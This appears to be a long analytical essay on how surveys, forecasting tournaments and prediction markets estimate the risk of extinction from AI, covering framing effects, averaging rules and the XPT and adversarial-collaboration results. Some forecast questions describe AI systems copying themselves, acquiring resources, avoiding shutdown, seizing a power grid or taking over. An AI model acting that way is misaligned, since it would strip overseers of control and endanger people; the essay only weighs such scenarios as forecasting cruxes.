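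Most respondents had probably never thought about the number before and took their sense of scale from the question, so the odds answers are no better a guide to the public's real opinion than the percentages. A chance of 1 in 15 million over 78 years amounts to one extinction in about 1.2 billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a chance nearer 1 in 13,000 over the same period, before counting any danger that people have created.

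The institute didn't try the odds format on the experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be enormous. The tournament's results give the employee's view some support. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format did not stop them from giving tiny numbers. A small effect is less certain for the AI researchers in ESPAI, who answered quickly and did not have to explain their numbers.

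Surveys of the public disagree even when people answer in percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its own earlier work, in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, compared with 2% in the institute's sample. The most common single answer in that earlier work was about 1%.

### Round numbers and earlier estimates

People who answer in percentages tend to choose multiples of 5 and 10. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5 will say 5% for any belief between 2.5% and 7.5%, so we can't tell from that answer whether they think the risk is above or below 5%.

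*Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a test in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament and scored them again. Superforecasters' scores got worse even when she rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points. Ordinary forecasters' scores got only slightly worse when she rounded to the nearest 20, so the finer differences between their numbers had carried almost no information. If AI researchers resemble ordinary forecasters, the difference between one researcher's 5% and another's 10% may not mean much.

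Anchoring is people's tendency to give an answer close to a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

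The XPT's background material on AI risk showed participants seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3%. One participant, who forecast 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% on the list as the extreme view and had not wanted to go above it.

The superforecasters had the same list, and their median was 0.38%, so anchoring alone can't have determined the answers. They may have been better at resisting it, or they may have distrusted the sources. To measure the effect, the institute would have had to hide the list from a random half of each group. Earlier estimates are also evidence, and a forecaster who judges them well founded can reasonably move toward them.

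### Very small chances

Forecasts near the end of a scale have more room to err in one direction than the other. A forecaster whose best judgement would be 0.1% can easily be five percentage points too high but can't be more than 0.1 points too low, so the average of many such forecasts will be too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research on this effect and on the related finding that people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

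A simple model of memory gives the effect a formula. Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting how many fit, but misread each case with a probability d. If the true frequency is p, their average estimate will be

(1 − 2d) × p + d.

If d is 5%, an event with a true probability of 0.1% gets an average estimate of 5.1%, and an event that never happens gets 5%. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) tested this model by asking people about the weather on a random day in Ireland. One group of 35 estimated the probabilities of events such as "rainy", "cold and windy" and "cold or cloudy". Their answers fitted the model's predictions that errors would cancel out in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), making it equal zero, but build up in other sums.

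People can draw on memories of many rainy days but have none of human extinction, so the model may not apply to this question. Still, it shows how an average of about 5% could come from people whose evidence points to almost no risk. It can't show that this has happened, because people who really believe the risk is 5% would give the same answers.

Asking about a rare event may also distort the answer. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people mostly treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but give these events too much weight once someone asks about them. It calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it. Forecasters usually correct such habits through feedback, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list slow feedback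 among the reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that odds can mislead too, because some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance when they see the larger number. The wording can also change how large a risk seems. One reader of the XPT results remarked that 0.1% sounds low while one in a thousand sounds high. The 2023 paper recommends giving statistics in several formats at once. A survey could follow this advice by showing "1 in 20" beside a respondent's 5% and asking whether they still agree with it.

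### Dividing 100% among categories

When people have to divide 100% among a list of possibilities, they tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so the result depends on how the survey splits up the possibilities. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment in which people judged why a car might fail to start. People who saw a full list of causes gave about 8% to the last category, "all other problems". A second group saw a shorter list that left out causes to which the first group had given about 39%. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%.

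ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence had five categories, so equal shares would be 20% each. In 2023 the mean answers for the four milder categories were between 18% and 29%, close enough to equal to suggest that the format may have influenced them. But the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the 16.2% that respondents gave when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment. The two questions describe slightly different outcomes and conditions, but the comparison gives no sign that the categories inflated the answers about disaster. A list with four kinds of disaster and one good outcome might well have inflated them.

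The format is also awkward for anyone who thinks the risk is tiny. A respondent who puts it at one in a million has to enter 0.0001% and make the other four answers add up to 99.9999%. Most people would enter zero or 1% instead.

### The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds

Once the answers are in, someone has to combine them. Write p₁ to pₙ for the answers of n people. The median is the middle answer when they stand in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The mean is

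(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. First convert each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 1/9. Then multiply the odds together and take the nth root:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Finally, convert the result back into a probability, G / (1 + G).

If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. The geometric mean of their odds (about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1) is 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. The same five answers can therefore give a result above, at or below 5%, depending on the averaging rule. The table shows what happens when one person changes their answer.

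| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| The lowest becomes zero | 5% | 13.2% | 0% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 5% | 23.0% | 8.2% |

The median doesn't move, which is the main argument for using it in a survey where some people may have answered carelessly. But it also doesn't reflect how high the top answers are, so it would still be 5% if the two highest were 5.1% and 5.2%, even though the group would be much less worried.

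The mean is the right rule for a reader who thinks one of the forecasters is correct but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds is only 3.2%, so the choice of rule again decides which side of 5% the answer falls on. For a more extreme case, suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, but the house is not safe to sleep in, because its chance of collapsing is about 25% if each surveyor is equally likely to be right.

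A small, very worried minority can determine the mean. If one person in ten answers 50% and everyone else answers zero, the mean is 5%. In ESPAI, the general extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean more than three times as high.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that it gives the same result whether experts update on the same evidence before or after their estimates are combined, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose the experts who gave 1% and 10% both learn something that multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten. Their estimates rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 25.1%. Combining the original estimates first and then multiplying the odds by ten also gives 25.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 30.9% if the experts update first and 36.8% if their estimates are combined first.

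*Aggregating forecasts* cites theoretical work by Allard and colleagues and empirical work by Satopää and colleagues in favour of the geometric mean of odds. This method has outperformed the mean and the median in large comparisons on questions with known answers. Few of those questions involved forecasts as far apart as one in a million and 50%, so the results are weaker evidence about how to average extinction forecasts.

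The geometric mean of odds makes sense when forecasters disagree because they have noisy readings of broadly similar evidence. The arithmetic mean is more appropriate when they hold rival theories of how AI will develop and one theory is roughly right. Disagreement about AI looks more like the second case, because much of it concerns what AI will be able to do and whether people could control it. But the arithmetic mean also gives full weight to every careless answer of 50%, so it suits a few forecasters who have thought hard better than thousands of survey answers.

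### The spread of answers in the XPT

The choice of averaging rule matters so much because the answers are so far apart. Among 88 superforecasters in the XPT, the highest probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, though two went much lower. The answers of the 15 general existential-risk specialists were closer together, but still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

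*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the answers to each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave at least two thirds of those zeros each time. A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, so the analysis excludes zeros. Excluding them also raises the result slightly under the other averaging rules. Some participants who answered zero may have thought extinction impossible, and others may have rounded down.

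Forecasters disagreed more over shorter horizons. The AI experts' highest forecast for extinction by 2030 was about ten billion times their lowest. This fits the difficulty people have putting numbers on tiny chances, since almost everyone thought extinction by then was very unlikely.

One analyst of the data concludes that people within a group disagree far more than the groups do with each other. The AI experts' median for 2100 was only eight times the superforecasters', while forecasts within a group differed by a factor of 100 billion. The same analysis finds somewhat more disagreement about AI than about nuclear war. Forecasts this far apart can't all be close to the truth, though neither finding establishes how wrong they are.

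Much of this spread doesn't matter to the question of whether the risk is above 5%. Two superforecasters who say one in a billion and one in a thousand differ by a factor of a million, but both would answer no. Ratios also exaggerate disagreement between low probabilities. Going from one in a billion to one in a million is a thousandfold increase but adds only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, while the tenfold increase from 5% to 50% adds 45 points.

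The tournament's published 95% confidence intervals are much narrower than this spread because they estimate how much the group's median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how much individuals disagree. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about five times the bottom for existential risk specialists. Rounding probably helped narrow the intervals, because a median changes little from sample to sample when many answers near the middle are the same.

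### Froolow's argument from uncertain inputs

The estimates so far came from people who gave one overall number. Another method is to split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. The health economist Froolow argued in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) that this method usually overestimates the risk, because it treats each step's probability as known when it is very uncertain.

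Froolow asked 42 people, recruited from online communities interested in AI risk, to estimate the probability of each of the six steps in a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The outcome was a catastrophe from an AI that its makers could not control, assuming that AGI is invented, with no deadline. Multiplying the group's typical answers gave 18.7%. Froolow then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six, 5,000 times over. The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 results was 1.6%, and about half of the results were below 3%.

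The drop occurs because a low answer can reduce a product by a larger factor than a high answer can increase it. If all six steps have a probability of 60%, the product is 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, a sixth of what it was. Changing one step to 100%, the highest possible, raises it only to 7.8%. When answers vary widely, most random combinations include at least one low answer.

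Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of alien civilisations. If a coin flip decided whether the universe held 10 billion civilisations besides ours or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. Froolow similarly concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

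Critics replied that the analogy fails when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. In Froolow's own results, there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. The mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%.

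This objection is correct, because when the computer picks the answers for each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, and the simulation isn't needed to find it. Froolow checked this at a reader's request and got 9.74%; missing answers caused the small difference. Treating the inputs as distributions therefore doesn't lower the mean. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% depends on using the geometric mean of odds, first for each step and then for the final results. Froolow conceded that there was a case for the ordinary mean, but maintained that any single number hides the distribution, which was the essay's main subject.

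The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few extreme respondents. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of answers to each step, as a reader suggested, raised the figure to about 7%. Almost all respondents thought the risk was higher than 1.6%, so that figure is a strange summary of their opinions.

Picking answers at random also combines answers from people who disagree on every step. If half the respondents to a two-step model say 90% for both steps and half say 10% for both, their own products are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Random mixing adds pairs of 90% and 10% that no respondent gave, and the mean falls to 25%. Froolow acknowledged that the method handles correlated answers poorly, but found the correlation in the survey too weak to change the conclusion.

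Other critics objected that the model has a single path to catastrophe and requires every step on it to happen. Six steps at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, so respondents who choose middling numbers because they are unsure will produce a low total. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would tend to raise the total instead. Froolow replied that nobody had published such a model with numbers, and that people who preferred one should build it.

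Even a perfect survey of this kind couldn't show how likely the world is to be a safe one. One person may answer 50% because they expect something like a coin flip in 2040, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Only the second believes that research could reveal the true level of danger.

Froolow's defence used the analogy of a house that may have faulty wiring. A buyer who hears that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year might take out expensive insurance. If the buyer then learns that the risk is 50% with one electrician's wiring and 1% with anyone else's, it makes sense to find out who did the work. This is good advice, but the 10% average is still the right number to use until the buyer finds out.

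## Tournaments and structured debate between experts and superforecasters

Respondents to ESPAI and Froolow's survey did not have to defend their estimates to anyone who disagreed. If forecasters differ because each knows something the others don't, a long argument should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

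### How the XPT worked

The tournament's 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction by AI.

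Participants first wrote down their forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the institute put experts and superforecasters in mixed teams to debate the questions. In the final stage, each mixed team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their own forecasts once more.

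The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award prizes, the institute used reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament cites drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The reader suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, reasoning that most academics would not spend months debating human extinction with strangers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts probably knew the case for AI risk before they joined.

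### Which medians are above 5%

The first two rows of the table show the medians for AI experts, and the last two show the medians for experts from all the tournament's subjects.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
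| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Of the median forecasts for AI, only the experts' forecast for a global catastrophe is above 5%. Someone who shares the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction would have to add more than 4.6 percentage points for other outcomes, such as unrecoverable collapse or extreme suffering, to get a total above 5%.

Doubts that very capable AI will arrive in time explain part of superforecasters' low estimates. In a separate survey, the institute asked them for the risk of extinction by AI if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median was 1%, which is more than four times the 0.225% they gave in the same survey without that condition but still far below 5%.

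Someone who held both of those medians could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because a 22.5% chance of AGI times a 1% risk if it arrives already equals the full 0.225%. Forecasters on the LEAP panel now expect AGI much sooner, but an earlier date alone could raise the superforecasters' total only to about 1%.

Although the superforecasters put a low probability on an AI catastrophe, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the different risks.

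### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds during the XPT, even among the most active, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid them for persuading others. Superforecasters and experts disagreed little about the near future. For example, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. On questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

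The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The organisers suggest that people look harder for evidence that suits them when their forecasts are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong soon. That would also apply to someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-billion chance, since that forecast won't be proved wrong soon either.

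People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from pandemics and nuclear war. A general sense of how dangerous the world is may therefore affect estimates of AI risk as much as anything specific to AI.

Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for comments, and by then had forgotten most of the reasoning. Another had never had a really productive disagreement in a written comment thread and wanted video calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have concentrated on a few, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

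Some participants also complained that others gave careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050. A few careless answers barely move a median, so they probably harmed the debate more than the results. One participant, McCluskey, did not notice any expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning. The institute says the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and researchers at think tanks.

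In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were hearing the arguments about AI extinction for the first time. A couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not have been enough to absorb them. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some readers wanted to know what the same people would say after the release.

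### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project that answered many of these complaints. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree learn to describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence should change their minds.

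The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put that chance at 10% or more, and began recruiting them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy for names.

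Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century might be the most important in history. Most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position.

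The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The ranges did not overlap, but at least one member of the concerned group finished below 5%.

Little of this small change in forecasts came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public reacted more strongly to AI risk after GPT-4's release than the three had expected. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

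Participants in adversarial collaborations are often stubborn, though perhaps not to this degree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected accounts from researchers who had taken part in other such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% isn't evidence of how common either view is. The project is more useful for testing why they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: poor understanding of each other's arguments, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long term, and differences in outlook that go beyond AI.

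### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both wrote that the sceptics' case rested on the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real-world evidence for theories of AI risk. They wrote that the concerned group's case rested on fast AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to take risks.

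A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that, in these lists, the sceptics did not mention the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because the sceptics thought of catastrophe as a long chain of events, any of which might fail to happen, while some of the concerned group thought of survival that way. The two groups could therefore list the same steps and still disagree about which outcome requires all of them.

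In the same survey, seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence against poor understanding as the main cause, which seems fair, since people can summarise an argument without seeing why someone finds it convincing.

### The search for a question that would settle it

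If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and longer on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

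The most effective question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Two participants, a sceptic given the alias Blake and a concerned participant given the alias Yael, illustrate how the question works.

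| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

They begin 22.7 points apart. If METR finds the abilities, the gap grows to about 30.3 points, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2. Combining their two estimates of METR's answer by the geometric mean of odds gives a 22.2% chance that it finds them. The expected gap is then

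0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

which is only one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. Most of it comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Neither person moves toward a compromise somewhere in the middle.

The next table gives each group's median answers for some of the other cruxes.

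| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
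| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

No answer to any of the 37 questions would raise the median sceptic's forecast to 5%. Even if the typical superforecaster's forecast rose to 5%, the median sceptic's would rise only to 1%. Of the events on the list, only a solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median forecast below 5%.

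These results partly follow from the rules of probability. A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can therefore give no more than a 2% chance to any event that would raise it to 5%, since 0.02 × 5% is 0.1%. No one should expect to find a question whose answer would change the sceptics' minds and that the sceptics already think likely to be answered that way, because they would have raised their forecasts already.

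The medians are also rough. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk if METR found the abilities was 0.25% when they had about ten minutes to answer, and 1% when they had about an hour for an almost identical question.

The list still shows what each group pays attention to. Sceptics would respond to demonstrations of harm, and the concerned group to progress in alignment research. For each group, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may trust their peers to notice new evidence, or may simply follow them. The answers to six questions, some on popular topics, would not change the typical member's forecast in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are deployed.

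### Different futures and different kinds of evidence

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking before 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

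Rosenberg and colleagues treat this 405-year gap as evidence that the disagreement about risk comes partly from different long-term expectations. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to surpass humans in everything that matters, including physical work. They also thought that AI systems would seldom develop goals that could lead to human extinction, that killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced AI, and that society would respond well to early warnings. In their forecasts for the next thousand years, they put most of the risk of serious harm from AI after 2100, which fits their expectation of slower progress.

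The groups also gave different weight to different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and many predicted disasters never came. They distrusted multi-step theoretical arguments about the future because such arguments have often been wrong. The concerned group was more willing to follow an argument to an unprecedented conclusion.

Both groups used base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The concerned group cited the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. The groups disagreed about which past events resemble the arrival of AI, and counting cases can't settle that disagreement.

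Readers of the study disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One argued that anybody who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide, so the concerned group needed long arguments regardless of how it usually reasons. Another replied that needing long arguments doesn't make them more reliable. This reader thought that an argument's failure to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that people in AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because they would have to give up the belief that their work may save the world.

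The sceptics were not persuaded, which is evidence against a high estimate, but weaker evidence than this reader suggests. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-range questions, and the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade them either. Nobody has established whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI. Personality may also matter, since the sceptics spent more time on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, but the organisers did not test whether it does.

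### Conditional trees

Some of the questions compared with the METR question came from a parallel project on finding good questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a forecast, here of human extinction by AI before 2100, and branches at events that would raise or lower it. An interviewee might begin at 10%, name an event by 2030 that would raise the forecast to 20%, and then name another by 2050 that would raise it further.

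The interviews lasted about an hour each. The team turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions and ranked them by value of information, a measure of how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 50%. Write D for the catastrophe and C for the event in the question. The value of information is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

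H(P(D)) − [P(C) × H(P(D given C)) + P(no C) × H(P(D given no C))].

Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives the event a 20% chance. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Using base-10 logarithms, their uncertainty is 0.244 now and will be 0.232 on average afterwards, an expected reduction of about 5%. In the adversarial collaboration, about half of the concerned participants had a question that was at least this informative to them, and half of the sceptics had one with an expected reduction of almost 10% or more.

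Eight sceptical superforecasters who had taken part in that project judged the 75 questions from the interviews, spending about a minute on each and then about 20 minutes on each of a short list. Their most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and society would fail to respond effectively. Learning the answer would resolve 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's ordinary rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of its voters from voting in a national election.

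McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from the interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. The most informative of the popular questions scored only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few forecasters that this difference could be due to chance.

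The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because the same eight people had helped to choose some of the short-listed questions through quick ratings, while the rival questions only had to be popular. The method is also laborious. Value of information measures how much people *expect* to learn, so a forecaster with a mistaken theory of AI risk can rate a useless question as highly informative.

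The eleven experts who also answered some of the questions gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether anyone had aligned advanced AI. But all the superforecasters were sceptical of AI risk and nearly all the experts were worried about it, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether forecasting skill, professional background or participants' estimates of the risk explained the difference.

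### Samotsvety

Skilled forecasters sometimes give high estimates. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a combined forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. This isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because some people could survive a takeover. But if more than a fifth of such takeovers killed everyone, Samotsvety's forecast would imply a chance of extinction above 5%.

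Samotsvety has an excellent record on short-range questions. A reader of the XPT results pointed out that it was one of the few forecasters to stand out in two of Scott Alexander's annual contests in a row, along with the Metaculus platform and possibly Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that this was a tiny sample and that forecasters in the same community may share its opinions about AI as well as its skill.

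## Markets, bets and rewards for forecasts that may never be settled

Months of paid argument barely changed anyone's forecast. Betting is another way to find out what people really believe. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a "yes" contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks it is 20% likely expects to gain the same by selling it. Their trading moves the price until neither side expects to gain by trading more, so people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%.

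### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A "yes" contract on human extinction pays only when nobody is left to spend the money. It is worth nothing to a trader, whether they think extinction is 1% or 90% likely. Either way they would sell it at any price above zero, so the price is almost no evidence of what they believe.

The problem extends to other events. Write X for extinction before a market settles. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows that a trader who ignores futures without survivors will pay

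P(E) × [1 − P(X given E)] / [1 − P(X)]

for a contract on event E, which is the probability of E given that humanity survives. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of seizing a country's power grid. Extinction before settlement is 10% likely overall, but 30% likely if the seizure happens. The contract is then worth 15.6 cents instead of 20. Traders would therefore underprice the events most closely tied to extinction. The same essay suggests that the payout problem is a large part of why the betting exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi have no markets on human extinction.

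In some odd cases, holders of "yes" could still collect winnings. Commenters on Manifold, a play-money market, give the example of every biological human having become a digital mind.

### The cost of waiting

A distant deadline also weakens the incentive to bet. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today (1/1.04^74). Suppose "yes" on extinction by 2100 costs 2 cents, "no" costs 98 cents, and the winning side pays $1. Someone certain that humanity will survive could buy "no" and make 2 cents by 2100, a return of about 0.03% a year. The same 98 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to nearly $18.

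Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is several cents too high. An exchange could solve this by paying interest on traders' deposits, but if humanity were destroyed, people who had bet "yes" still couldn't collect their winnings.

### Prices and forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Someone commenting on its behalf on Astral Codex Ten explained that forecasters don't bet. They receive scores and build a track record, and Metaculus encourages them to give their true beliefs on extinction questions.

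Forecasters on Metaculus don't have to tie up money, but they still can't receive a score after extinction. If a Brier score counts only when humanity survives, someone who thinks the probability of extinction is p but reports q expects a penalty of (1 − p) × q², which is smallest when q is zero. Users have joked about reporting zero for this reason. One user estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a given forecaster will be alive in 2100, still care and find Metaculus still running. At those odds, forecasters can expect to gain almost nothing by reporting zero or by forecasting carefully.

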